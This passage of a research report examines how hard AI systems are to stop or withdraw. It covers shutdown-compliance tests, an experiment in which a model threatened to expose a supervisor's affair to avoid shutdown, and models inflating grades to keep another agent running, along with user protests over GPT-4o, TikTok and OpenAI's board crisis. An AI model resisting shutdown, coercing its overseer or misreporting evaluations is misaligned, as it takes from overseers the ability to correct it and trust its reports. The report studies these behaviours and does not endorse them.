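The tests also give a little evidence on whether models become harder to stop as their work progresses. On the first set of problems, the failure rate rose from 0.3% near the start of a recording to 1.2% near the end, partly because models more often said that they had nearly finished. On Terminal-Bench 2, it peaked at 4.5% around the middle and fell to 1.9% by the end. In the recordings of real developers, it stayed roughly level. These results show no consistent trend, and because they measure changes within a single task, they provide little evidence about a system that people have used for years.

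To see whether the models could have recognised the tests, Biyani and colleagues had two other models rate how much each transcript looked like an evaluation. The standard programming problems scored close to the maximum of 1. The recordings of real developers scored 0.79, about the same as the 0.81 for transcripts of ordinary use from a separate collection. The low failure rates on those recordings are therefore somewhat more reassuring than the equally low rates on the standard problems.

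These tests measure whether a model cooperates with an order to stop. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can usually end the process without the model's cooperation. The tests also begin only after the order is given, so a model that had persuaded its operator never to give the order would get a perfect score, as Biyani and colleagues point out. The tests would therefore not detect a strategy of gaining users and making shutdown unattractive.

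One earlier experiment did give a model the chance to prevent the order. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes how Anthropic's researchers gave Claude 4 access to fictional emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut the model down that afternoon and was having an affair. Claude threatened to expose the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. The result shows that a model can put pressure on its overseer, but because the researchers had invented both the plan and the affair, it doesn't show how often a model would do so in a real company.

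### A goal or a confusing instruction

Researchers disagree about what such results mean. Much of the dispute concerns an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues (2026), which Thorstad examines in detail. The experimenters gave thirteen models a list of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, avoided the shutdown and kept working in 88% to 95% of runs.

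Clearer instructions lowered the rate a lot. When the researchers told the models to comply with a shutdown, it fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When they said that shutdown took priority over "literally any other instruction", Grok 4's rate fell to 2%.

Thorstad also cites a Google DeepMind team that went further and told three models exactly how to comply. None then avoided shutdown, even when told that a more capable system would replace them. A model with a strong survival drive should have resisted being replaced. The team did not test Grok 4, the model that had resisted most under clearer instructions.

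On one reading, the models resisted shutdown because it was unclear which of two conflicting instructions mattered more: to finish the problems, or to accept a shutdown that would prevent them from finishing. Thorstad accepts that the experiment shows some resistance to shutdown in some situations. But he doubts that we can learn much from it about catastrophes, because nothing harmful depended on the maths problems, it was a single study of a single task, and most of the persistent resistance came from one model.

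The other reading is that the models avoided shutdown because it would have stopped them from doing their task, as with Russell's coffee-fetching machine. On this view, clearer instructions worked because the models put more weight on following instructions than on finishing the problems. They still had a reason to avoid shutdown and could act on it in a situation that no instruction covered.

The two sides mostly agree that the models were trying to complete their tasks, but they disagree about how reassuring that is. The problem is manageable if a plain instruction to put shutdown first works in every situation, because developers can add it. It is much more serious if the instruction works only in situations developers anticipate, or fails when a model has acquired a goal of its own in training.

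The later tests by Biyani and colleagues bear on the first of these questions because they removed some of the ambiguity, giving models a direct order and a way to confirm it. Failures were rare under these conditions, but they still occurred. In the recordings of real developers, about 61% of the failures came after the model had checked the order and received confirmation that it was genuine. These cases make up less than 1% of all the tests on those recordings, but confusion about who gave the order can't explain them.

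The models gave mixed reasons. In 39% of the failures on Terminal-Bench 2, the model wrote that the order looked suspicious, although few of those models had used the signature check. In another 22%, the model wrote that the task mattered more. When ordered to stop because of the budget, Kimi K3 sometimes misread the order as a reason to hurry, and wrote that it needed to apply its fix "before running out of budget". In another case it confirmed that an order was genuine but still asked to postpone the shutdown because it hadn't yet submitted its work. A model's stated reason may not be the cause of its behaviour, but these statements look more like misplaced diligence than a wish to survive.

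None of this rules out stronger resistance from a model with a goal that its developers didn't give it. Biyani and colleagues tested only goals given in the models' instructions, and only in programming.

### Protecting another model

An AI system's defenders can also include other AI systems. Potter and colleagues (2026) reported that language models sometimes act to prevent another model's shutdown. *Peer preservation in LLMs*, a replication from the same year, tested five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5. In a typical case, a model had to grade another AI agent's work, and an honest grade would have led to that agent's shutdown.

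The replication confirmed the general pattern. Some models gave the other agent a better grade than it deserved or otherwise acted to keep it running, and they did so more often when the record showed that the two had worked well together. Some models openly refused to do the task, which is much easier for an overseer to deal with because the overseer then knows it needs another evaluator.

The replication also replaced the other agent with a human employee who would lose their job after a low grade. Across the four models tested, the human received about as much protection as the AI agent, so loyalty among AI systems is an unlikely explanation. The models may be reluctant to harm whoever they are grading, as many human managers are. Either way, an overseer that relies on AI models to evaluate other models may receive evidence of danger late or in a weakened form.

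The direction of these results is more reliable than the exact rates. The replication used 50 runs per condition, and its results for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the original ones by more than 20 percentage points. When Potter's team reran that model with an unchanged setup, their results also differed from those they had published, possibly because Google had updated the model in the meantime. Longer reasoning made the behaviour more common in Gemini 3 Flash but less common in GPT-5.2. A developer would therefore have to repeat such tests after each update.

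### Italy's block on ChatGPT

Shutting down a model can be disruptive even if it stops as soon as its overseer asks. To measure how this disruption grows with use, researchers would have to withdraw the same system from similar workplaces after, say, one, three and five years. The studies below instead measure what happened over days or months, mostly to people who could expect to get the system back.

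Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns from 1 April 2023 until late that month. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, the economists Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) used the block as a natural experiment to study more than 8,000 programmers on GitHub, a website where people store and share code. They compared changes in Italian programmers' activity with changes in Austria and France over the same days. This design removes the effect of anything that affected all three countries equally, such as the approach of Easter.

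In the study, Italian programmers were about 50% less likely to release software on the first two working days after the block, and then releases returned to normal. The drop appeared only among users who listed an employer or other organisation on their profile. But only about 2.4% of programmers release software on a given day, and the three other measures of activity showed no clear change.

The apparent recovery could have several causes. Kreitmeir and Raschky infer that programmers spent the first two days finding ways around the block and then went back to work. Google searches about virtual private networks, which can hide a user's location, rose in Italy after the block, as did the use of Tor, an anonymity tool. But their data on these tools covers whole countries, so it can't show that the programmers who stopped releasing software were the ones using them.

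What we can conclude about how disruptive a shutdown would be depends on why programmers recovered quickly. If they evaded the block, the disruption was short because the intervention failed. If they switched to another AI tool, ChatGPT was easy to replace, but losing all such tools might have been much worse. The quick recovery shows that they could easily do without AI only if they went back to working without it.

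*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) replaced the first paper and reached different results. It studied more than 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison and used broader measures of output. The block had no systematic effect on experienced programmers' overall output, although they did slightly less routine work such as fixing bugs. Less experienced programmers became about 10% more likely to record some output on the first two working days, and the quality of their work improved. The effect shrank after that.

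A possible explanation is that ChatGPT's mistakes wasted beginners' time. The paper cites Kabir and colleagues (2024), who found that 52% of ChatGPT's answers to 517 programming questions were wrong. Beginners would have had more trouble noticing the errors.

Together, the two papers give little reason to think that blocking ChatGPT in April 2023 did Italian programmers much harm. But ChatGPT was only about four months old, and programmers could still use GitHub Copilot, a more specialised AI tool for writing code. AI models have since become far better at programming and do much more of it. A similar block today could have a very different effect, and we can't estimate the size of that effect from Italy's experience.

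### Four days without language models

*Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied ten people in South Korea, chosen because they used language models often and depended on them. They were asked to go without the models for four working days and keep a diary. Most were students, and the others were a junior developer, an English teacher, a content creator and a DJ.

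All ten got through the four days, but with some difficulty. Some worked overtime, accepted lower standards or gave up on tasks. Others postponed work until the study was over. Several found it awkward to ask colleagues for help, although two of those who did ask found people more helpful than a language model. The junior developer described himself as someone "who can't even catch a bug".

Participants also reported some benefits, such as understanding their work better and feeling more strongly that it was their own. A few realised that they had been handing over tasks central to their profession.

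With ten volunteers and no comparison group, the study can show what kinds of disruption occur, but not how common or serious they are. The sample could overstate or understate the disruption. The researchers picked heavy users, who would miss AI more than most people. But one participant said she wouldn't have joined if she'd had a coding assignment due that week, so people may have stayed away when going without AI would have hurt them most.

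A short, planned absence also differs from a permanent one because people can postpone tasks until the AI returns, and those who do avoid most of the loss. But four days is too short to relearn a skill or hire someone. A permanent withdrawal might therefore be more disruptive than a four-day absence at first and less disruptive after a year.

Studying an unplanned outage would avoid relying on volunteers. A failure at the internet company Cloudflare disrupted ChatGPT and many other services in November 2025, but Oh and colleagues cite only news reports of its effect on work. A study of that outage would also have to separate the effect of losing ChatGPT from the effect of losing the other services.

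### Skills that fade

Withdrawing an AI system would become more disruptive over time if people lost the skills they needed to work without AI. Overseers would also find it harder to know when to withdraw a system, because they use many of the same skills to notice its mistakes. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that people who supervise AI agents are already losing these skills.

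The argument builds on what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. As a machine takes over more of a job, its operator gets less practice and pays less attention. The operator still has to step in when the machine fails, which is usually when the job is hardest.

AI agents add to this problem because they produce more than a person can read. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which people who must repeatedly approve an agent's next step stop looking closely at what they approve. Experienced programmers also take shortcuts. Some assume that an agent will do what its plan says, or that code must be correct because it passed its tests.

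An AI system becomes much harder to replace when its overseers lack the skill to understand its work, but not when they have only stopped checking it. A programmer who has stopped reading an agent's code can start again tomorrow if their employer allows the time, while one who can no longer understand the code may need months of practice. Programmers who learned the job with AI may never have had the skill.

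The position paper by Mitchell and colleagues makes a good case that oversight skill can decline, though much of its evidence comes from older kinds of automation or short experiments. It doesn't measure whether, or how fast, supervisors of AI agents are losing that skill.

A more direct measurement comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera for growths called adenomas, which can become cancerous. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies that experienced doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI, before and after the centres introduced an AI system that points out possible growths. The share of these colonoscopies in which the doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

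The doctors may have come to rely on the system and searched less carefully without it. But Budzyń and colleagues didn't randomly choose which doctors would be exposed to AI, so a change in the patients or in the doctors' workload could explain some of the fall. The study also covered only a few months, so it can't show whether detection would have kept falling, levelled off, or recovered once the doctors got used to working alone again.

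If AI did cause the fall, withdrawing the system would now do more harm, even if the system never improved. Suppose doctors find adenomas in 28% of examinations without AI and 32% with it. Withdrawing the system immediately would lower the detection rate by 4 percentage points. If the doctors' unaided rate later fell to 22%, withdrawal would lower detection by 10 points, at least until they regained their skill. A hospital that measured only the detection rate with AI would see a steady 32%, with no sign that the loss from withdrawal had more than doubled.

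## Users who defend a product: GPT-4o and TikTok

Outside experiments, users have sometimes defended a product against its overseer. They protested when OpenAI retired GPT-4o, one of the models behind its chatbot ChatGPT, and when the US government tried to make the Chinese company ByteDance give up the video app TikTok. In both cases the overseer backed down at first and later got at least part of what it wanted.

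### OpenAI's first attempt to retire GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. According to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026), the model was ChatGPT's default for 451 days, longer than any later model up to August 2026.

Part of GPT-4o's appeal came from its training. OpenAI showed users millions of pairs of slightly different answers and trained updates on their preferences, according to *Inside OpenAI’s decision to kill the AI model that people loved*, a Wall Street Journal report republished by To Vima. People inside the company credited GPT-4o with large increases in daily users. GPT-4o also flattered people. An April 2025 update made the flattery so obvious that OpenAI reversed it, but the earlier version flattered people too.

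On 7 August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning. Complaints quickly filled the ChatGPT forum on Reddit. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes some people who had lost a way of working and others who felt they had lost a companion. Within days, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that GPT-4o would return, and the company restored it for paying subscribers. He said it was a mistake to suddenly remove models that people used in their work.

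The protest made keeping the model offline unattractive, but OpenAI could still have done it. A company that believed GPT-4o was about to cause a catastrophe would probably have put up with angry customers. Platformer recommended that labs give several months' notice before withdrawing a model, but it made a similar exception.

### Who protested in August

In *Please, don’t kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) studied 1,482 English-language posts that 381 accounts on X made with the hashtag #keep4o between 6 and 14 August 2025. Two researchers read every post and coded it for signs of dependence or attachment.

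About 13% of the posts described dependence on GPT-4o for work or other practical purposes. One person called the model a partner in their creative business and its removal a huge blow. More posts, about 27%, expressed attachment to the model itself, often in the language of grief, and about 6% did both.

Lai also looked at what might have turned disappointment into a political demand. Among posts that mentioned a loss of choice, 27.7% also referred to users' rights or their say in such decisions, compared with 14.9% of other posts. The share was 51.6% among posts with words such as "forced" or "imposed", though there were only 31 such posts. Posts that mentioned a loss of choice weren't clearly more likely to express grief.

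If losing the choice caused these demands, an overseer could reduce organised protest by leaving users some options, even if they still missed the model. But people who already think in terms of rights are probably more likely to write that a change was "forced" on them. Lai therefore treats the result as an association.

The sample also overrepresents committed protesters. Everyone in it used the campaign's hashtag, and the ten most active accounts wrote 28% of the posts. Lai's percentages describe nine days of the campaign and don't measure how many ChatGPT users depended on GPT-4o or loved it.

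Naito (2025) drew a much stronger conclusion in *The GPT-4o Shock*, arguing that users' attachment can rapidly narrow the period in which developers and regulators can still change a model. The study examined 150 posts written in the first 48 hours. Of the Japanese posts, 78% expressed emotional attachment, compared with 38% of the English ones. But the posts provide little evidence about what OpenAI was able to do, and the company withdrew the model again six months later.

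### The retirement that held

OpenAI restricted GPT-4o before trying again to withdraw it. Users had to pay at least $20 a month and select the model from a sub-menu for each new chat. By late September, ChatGPT could also switch to another model partway through a sensitive conversation, whichever model the user had chosen. In October, Altman said GPT-4o was harming some users but promised to keep it available to paying adults, at least for now.

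Meanwhile, families and users were suing OpenAI. The parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued in August 2025. *He was 17 and asked ChatGPT for help* (Ortutay, 2025) reported that seven more lawsuits in November claimed that ChatGPT had driven people to suicide or harmful delusions, and that OpenAI had released GPT-4o despite internal warnings. OpenAI called the cases heartbreaking and said it was reviewing the claims. By early February 2026, a California judge had agreed to consolidate 13 lawsuits.

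On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. The main reasons it gave were that newer models now offered the warmth and creative help users had missed, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. The announcement didn't mention the lawsuits, but people briefed on the decision told the Wall Street Journal that OpenAI had also found the model's potential for harm hard to contain.

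The protest was larger this time. More than 20,000 people signed petitions, and some users began building their own versions of the model (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*). Wu collected 61,846 posts with the campaign's hashtag from August 2025 to March 2026 and found that posting peaked around the February retirement. OpenAI retired the model anyway and didn't bring it back to ChatGPT.

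The withdrawal was only partial. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* (2026), business and education customers could use GPT-4o inside their own customised chatbots until 3 April. Software developers also kept some access through OpenAI's programming interface. OpenAI removed the version that had tracked ChatGPT's from that interface on 17 February, but Wu found that an older version, from November 2024, was still available there in August 2026.

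### Why the second attempt succeeded

The same overseer had failed to withdraw the same model six months earlier. Several things had changed in between.

| | August 2025 | February 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Notice | None | About two weeks |
| Access to GPT-4o | Default model for ChatGPT users | Paying users who selected it, about 0.1% of all users each day |
| Main replacement | GPT-5, released the same day | GPT-5.2, with settings for warmth and tone |
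| Lawsuits over suicide and delusions | The first well-known case came later that month | 13 consolidated cases |
| Result | OpenAI restored the model within days | The model stayed retired |

Advance notice did little to calm the campaign. The #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) complained of broken promises and too little warning, and posting rose after the announcement. But notice may have made the withdrawal less disruptive for people who had to move their work to another model. OpenAI gave the most time to business and education customers, who were probably the most likely to have built GPT-4o into their routines.

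It is harder to say whether the substitutes had improved. Many campaigners thought not. Among the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, Wu counts 28% that said the alternatives weren't equivalent. (An AI model sorted the posts, and Wu's checks on its accuracy are still preliminary.)

Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, tested the common complaint that newer models had lost their empathy. They ran 14 scripted emotional conversations five times each on three OpenAI models, and an automated system scored every reply out of ten. GPT-4o averaged 8.73 for empathy and the newer GPT-5-mini 8.83, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-5-mini was better than GPT-4o at recognising a crisis (9.20 to 8.41) but worse at avoiding unsafe advice (9.28 to 9.70).

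These scores don't establish whether users had a good replacement. Keeman and Keeman scored the models with their own product, didn't test GPT-5.2, and used a ten-turn script, which can't reproduce months of shared history. GPT-5-mini came out in August 2025, so if the scores measured what users cared about, users already had an adequate substitute when the first retirement failed. If the scores didn't measure that, they don't support OpenAI's claim that its newer models had solved the problem.

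The drop in users explains more. In August, OpenAI took away a model that people had been using by default the day before. By February, most of them had been using something else for six months, and OpenAI had much less revenue to lose.

The 0.1% figure understates GPT-4o's popularity because it is a share of all ChatGPT users, including free users who couldn't select the model. If one user in twenty paid, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those with access. Even 0.1% of all users could be hundreds of thousands of people.

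OpenAI also caused much of the decline by restricting who could use the model and making it harder to find. An overseer that can't withdraw a system all at once may therefore be able to do it in stages, by making something else the default, then limiting access, and then retiring the system once few people use it. This approach would be a poor way to deal with an urgent danger, because in this case it took six months, during which the model remained available to people it might harm.

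Finally, the lawsuits made it more costly to keep GPT-4o, and the plaintiffs' lawyers credit them with pushing OpenAI to act. The number of users, the substitutes and the legal risk all changed over the same six months, so this one case can't show how much each mattered. But OpenAI did not give in when the protest was largest, so the volume of protest is a poor measure of how hard a model is to withdraw.

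GPT-4o's popularity also created opponents. The Human Line Project, a support group, had collected about 300 cases of chatbot-related delusions and said that most involved GPT-4o. On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI. They accuse it of, among other things, making false claims about safety and using flattery to build dependence (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The states sued even though hundreds of millions of people were using ChatGPT by then.

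### Congress, two presidents and TikTok

TikTok shows what can happen when a government tries to restrict a product that much of the population uses, though it isn't an AI lab. President Trump first tried to ban the app in August 2020 over concerns that the Chinese government could obtain Americans' data and influence what they saw. A federal court blocked the ban, and President Biden later revoked Trump's orders (Washington Examiner, *TikTok’s US overhaul triggers 150% surge in app deletions*, 2026).

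In March 2024, Congress considered a bill to make ByteDance sell TikTok. On the day of a House committee's vote, the app showed users a message urging them to call their representatives and helped them find the number. Calls flooded congressional offices. The committee approved the bill 50 to 0, and the House passed it 352 to 65 the following week. Some members said the calls had made them more worried by showing how easily the company could mobilise Americans. Biden signed a revised version of the bill in April.

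The law required app stores and hosting companies to stop supporting TikTok unless ByteDance sold the app by 19 January 2025. Companies that didn't comply would face fines of up to $5,000 per user, but people could still legally use the app. The Supreme Court upheld the law unanimously two days before the deadline.

Neither Biden nor Trump enforced the law. Biden decided not to act in his last days in office, and Trump, who by then opposed a ban, ordered a 75-day delay soon after his inauguration, according to The Hill's *Support for TikTok ban plunged over past 2 years*. Three Democratic senators asked the administration to work with Congress on a later deadline. Trump then extended the delay several times, although the law allowed only one extension of up to 90 days, and only if a sale was well advanced. For a year, the government was unwilling to enforce a valid law that carried severe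 penalties.

In January 2026, a new joint venture took control of TikTok in the United States. ByteDance kept 19.9%, just below the 20% at which the law treats a company as under foreign control. The rest belongs to mostly American-led investors, including Oracle, Silver Lake and MGX with 15% each. The venture plans to store American users' data with Oracle and retrain the app's recommendation algorithm on that data.

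The government got a change of ownership a year late. How much safer this made Americans depends partly on how independent the retrained algorithm is of ByteDance, which is difficult for outsiders to check. The delay would have mattered much more if the Chinese government had been using the app to do serious harm during that year.

The sale let users keep the app they had defended, so they had much less reason to resist a sale than a ban. Some were still unhappy, and average daily deletions of the app rose by nearly 150% after the announcement, according to figures from the research firm Sensor Tower cited in the Washington Examiner. A government could similarly change who controls an AI lab, or restrict what the lab develops next, without taking its chatbot offline. This would probably anger fewer users than shutting down the chatbot.

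### Why support for a ban fell

Public support for banning TikTok fell from 50% in March 2023 to 34% in early 2025, according to Pew Research Center's *Fewer Americans now support TikTok ban* (2025), a survey of 5,123 American adults. Opposition rose from 22% to 32%, and the remaining third weren't sure. 12% of TikTok users supported a ban, compared with 45% of non-users.

Despite the large gap between users and non-users, it is unlikely that support fell because more people joined TikTok. For support to be 12% among users, 45% among non-users and 34% overall, about a third of adults must use the app. If nobody had used it in 2023, and non-users had held the same views then as in 2025, support in 2023 would have been 45%, not the actual 50%. Even growth from zero to a third of adults would therefore explain only 11 points of the 16-point fall.

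Actual growth was far slower. TikTok claimed 150 million American users in March 2023 and 170 million in early 2024, an increase of about 13%. If the share of adults using the app also grew by about 13%, to a third, it rose by about four percentage points, which would have reduced support for a ban by only a little over one point. The true effect could be even smaller, because people who dislike TikTok are less likely to install it.

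Support for a ban also fell among people who didn't use TikTok. The app's growth could have influenced them indirectly, through children or friends who used it. But very little of the fall came from new users who turned against a ban because they wanted to keep the app.

Party leaders may also have weakened support for a TikTok ban. Trump tried to ban the app in 2020 but opposed a ban in March 2024, arguing that it would help Facebook. Between 2023 and 2025, support fell more among Republicans (from 60% to 39%) than among Democrats (from 43% to 30%), and Republican voters may well have followed Trump.

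But most of the decline happened before Trump changed his position. Pew measured support at 38% in autumn 2023. It fell to 32% by summer 2024 and was roughly the same in early 2025, after Trump had suspended enforcement. His reversal could have caused some of the later fall, especially among Republicans, but not the first 12 points. It also doesn't easily explain why support fell among Democrats around the time a Democratic president signed the law.

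The early fall most likely happened because public alarm faded after people heard serious warnings but saw no obvious disaster. Pew ran its March 2023 survey around the time Congress publicly questioned TikTok's chief executive, when warnings about the app were widely reported. The share of Americans who saw TikTok as a national security threat also fell, from 59% in May 2023 to 49% in early 2025.

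Falling public support would be a problem for an overseer with weak evidence even if the number of users stayed the same. Support may be highest just after a warning and then decline while officials write a law, defend it in court and wait for the deadline. By summer 2024, half of U.S. adults also doubted that a ban would happen, according to Pew Research Center's *Support for a U.S. TikTok ban continues to decline*, and that doubt may have made the threat seem less serious.

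Pew also asked opponents of a ban for their reasons, and the answers show that a product's allies don't have to be its users.

| Major reason for opposing a ban | TikTok users | Non-users |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It would restrict free speech | 74% | 75% |
| TikTok provides information and entertainment | 76% | 37% |
| There isn't enough evidence of a threat | 67% | 51% |
| It would hurt people who rely on TikTok for income | 57% | 31% |

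TikTok users were about twice as likely as non-users to mention the app's practical benefits, but the two groups were almost equally likely to mention free speech. A good substitute might have weakened the objection about practical benefits without affecting the one about free speech. Many opponents in both groups also said the evidence was too weak, and stronger public evidence might have won some of them over.

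TikTok's users may have influenced Trump more than they influenced public opinion. His campaign joined the app in June 2024, and after the election he credited it with helping him win over young voters. A politician who finds a platform useful has a reason to protect it, whatever most voters think. Donors, rivalry with Facebook or a wish to negotiate a deal with China could also explain his change of mind, and it isn't clear from his public statements which mattered most.

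### Consumers as political allies

In *Are We All Amazon Primed?* (2020), the political scientists Pepper Culpepper and Kathleen Thelen give a more general account of why governments hesitate to restrict popular technology companies. Two sources of business power are familiar: companies can spend money on lobbying and campaigns, and they can threaten to take jobs and investment elsewhere. Platforms such as Amazon, Google and Uber have a further advantage, because millions of consumers rely on them every day and don't want to lose that convenience.

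These consumers can influence politicians without organising or even thinking about politics. Politicians expect them to be angry if a new rule makes a service worse, so they may avoid proposing it. A company can also contact its users through its product, as TikTok did. According to Culpepper and Thelen, this power weakens when people think of themselves as citizens rather than consumers, for instance after a privacy scandal.

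If the theory is right, protests like those over GPT-4o show only part of the effect, because fear of protest also keeps officials from proposing some restrictions. This also makes the theory hard to test, since a government that leaves a popular company alone may fear the company's users or may see no good reason to intervene.

New York City failed to limit the growth of the taxi app Uber in 2015 but succeeded in 2018, when Uber was much larger. After Mayor Bill de Blasio proposed the 2015 limit, Uber added a "de Blasio" option to its app, which showed users the long waits it said they would face and invited them to email the city. The city dropped the plan within days. In August 2018, the city council froze new licences for most ride-hailing vehicles for a year. By then there was much more evidence of crowded streets and low pay for drivers, so the city, like the overseer of GPT-4o, had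 a stronger case for acting than when it first failed.

The TikTok vote in March 2024 is another counterexample, since users' calls failed to stop the bill and may have helped it. Later events fit the theory better, because legislators passed a law that would take effect nine months later, but neither president wanted to be responsible for taking the app away. Users may have more influence when an intervention is about to affect them than when officials are still discussing it. If so, a law that restricts an AI lab at a future date could pass easily and still fail when the date arrives.

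Consumers don't always vote for convenience. In May 2016, Uber and its rival Lyft asked voters in Austin, Texas, to replace city rules that required fingerprint checks for drivers. The companies spent more than $8 million on the campaign and lost by 56% to 44%. Both then stopped operating in the city, and smaller services took over some of their business. But the companies also lobbied the state government, and in 2017 Texas replaced the city's rules with weaker ones. Uber and Lyft then returned to Austin.

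## Boards and governments that tried to restrain AI labs

Staff and investors can also protect a lab from its overseers. In November 2023, OpenAI's staff and its largest investor made the board reverse its firing of chief executive Sam Altman in five days, without a campaign by ChatGPT users.

### OpenAI's board fires its chief executive

In 2023, a nonprofit board controlled OpenAI, including the business that sold its models. The directors' duty was to OpenAI's mission of making advanced AI benefit humanity. Investors had no vote, and Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, had no seat on the board. The directors could dismiss the chief executive by majority vote, so they had more direct formal authority over the lab than any regulator did.

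On 16 November, four of OpenAI's six directors signed the decision to remove Sam Altman, according to The Verge Today. They were Helen Toner, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. The other two directors were Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The board announced the decision the next day. The main reason it gave was that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it, but it offered no examples.

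Brockman resigned that evening. On 20 November, Microsoft said it would hire him and Altman to lead a new AI research team. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned. The signatories said Microsoft had promised jobs for everyone. Altman returned five days after his removal (Bloomberg Government, *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*). Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board.

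Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's staff reduced what the board could achieve by standing firm. The board had authority over OpenAI, but not over its employees or what they knew. At Microsoft, the employees could have continued similar research under the same leaders, outside the board's oversight. Toner reportedly told executives that letting OpenAI collapse could be consistent with its mission, so at least one director might have accepted the enormous losses from a shutdown. But the collapse would no longer have restrained Altman. In the threshold model, the chance that intervention would work had fallen sharply within a few days.

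The US government would have been in a stronger position than OpenAI's board, because its laws would still have applied to the staff if they had moved to Microsoft.

### Powerful allies or a poor explanation

The board may have lost because Altman had powerful allies, or because it explained its decision so badly that few people supported it. Evidence for both came out in spring 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

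The directors knew much more than they had told the public. Sutskever testified that he had spent about a year gathering evidence of a "consistent pattern of lying" by Altman, according to RTÉ. He gave the board a 52-page memo based partly on screenshots and documents from Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer, according to The Verge Today. Murati testified that Altman would tell one person one thing and another the opposite (Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026)).

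Toner testified that a pattern of behaviour, rather than any single act, led to Altman's firing. She also said she learned of ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter (Robertson and Lopatto). Altman denied trying to deceive the board, spoke of "misunderstandings" and criticised how it handled his removal (ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*).

Most employees had seen none of this evidence when they signed the letter. The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed the firing for OpenAI, which published a summary in March 2024. The firm found that the directors had acted within their discretion, but had fired Altman without warning important stakeholders, carrying out a full inquiry or letting him respond. It also found that his conduct did not require his removal, and that concerns about product safety had not caused the firing. The episode is therefore poor evidence about what would happen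 if a board tried to stop a model it believed was dangerous.

A fuller explanation might have won over some of the staff, but it probably wouldn't have been enough, because Sutskever and Murati knew the evidence better than almost anyone and both signed the letter. Sutskever said publicly that he regretted his part in the firing. Many employees were also about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion, and the sale was unlikely to survive the company's collapse.

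The timing fits the worry that a lab gains allies while an overseer gathers evidence. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, so the year Sutskever spent gathering evidence was roughly ChatGPT's first. OpenAI's valuation was below $30 billion at the start of 2023 and nearly three times as high by November. Microsoft made most of its $13 billion commitment during that year. Staff and investors therefore had far more to lose by the time the directors acted.

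But the directors probably couldn't have acted much sooner. Sutskever said in a 2025 deposition that he had waited until most of the board was not obviously friendly with Altman. Three other directors left during 2023, which made a majority against Altman possible, but by then the board was losing the ability to make his removal last.

Altman's influence also helps explain why the board prepared so badly. Toner said in 2024 that the directors kept their plan secret because they expected Altman to do everything he could to stop them if he found out. Secrecy allowed them to hold the vote but left them without supporters afterwards. If the directors had shown Microsoft and senior staff the evidence first, they might have kept those groups' support, or Altman might have heard of the plan and blocked it.

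### The defence department's demand

In 2026, the US government tried to punish Anthropic for restricting how the military could use its model, Claude. The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, was the overseer in this case, but it was also a customer that had come to rely on Claude.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts a dispute between Anthropic and the defence department over how Claude could be used. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the department gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn, the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up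 most of its other restrictions but kept those two.

The department argued that a supplier shouldn't decide which lawful operations the military may carry out. The argument is serious because voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. An official also told Axios that it would be unworkable to negotiate individual uses with Anthropic or have Claude block some unexpectedly (Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026)).

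Anthropic replied that Claude wasn't reliable enough to kill without human control, and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance AI makes possible. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the exceptions concerned broad areas of use, not operational decisions, according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). He also offered to help the department move to another supplier. The restrictions were contract terms, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them on the department's systems.

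On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, a label Congress created to keep sabotaged technology out of sensitive government systems. Alternatively, he might treat the company as too important to lose and invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, but gave departments such as defence six months to phase them out. Hegseth also barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even non-military business. He issued the formal designation on 3 March.

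### How hard Claude was to replace

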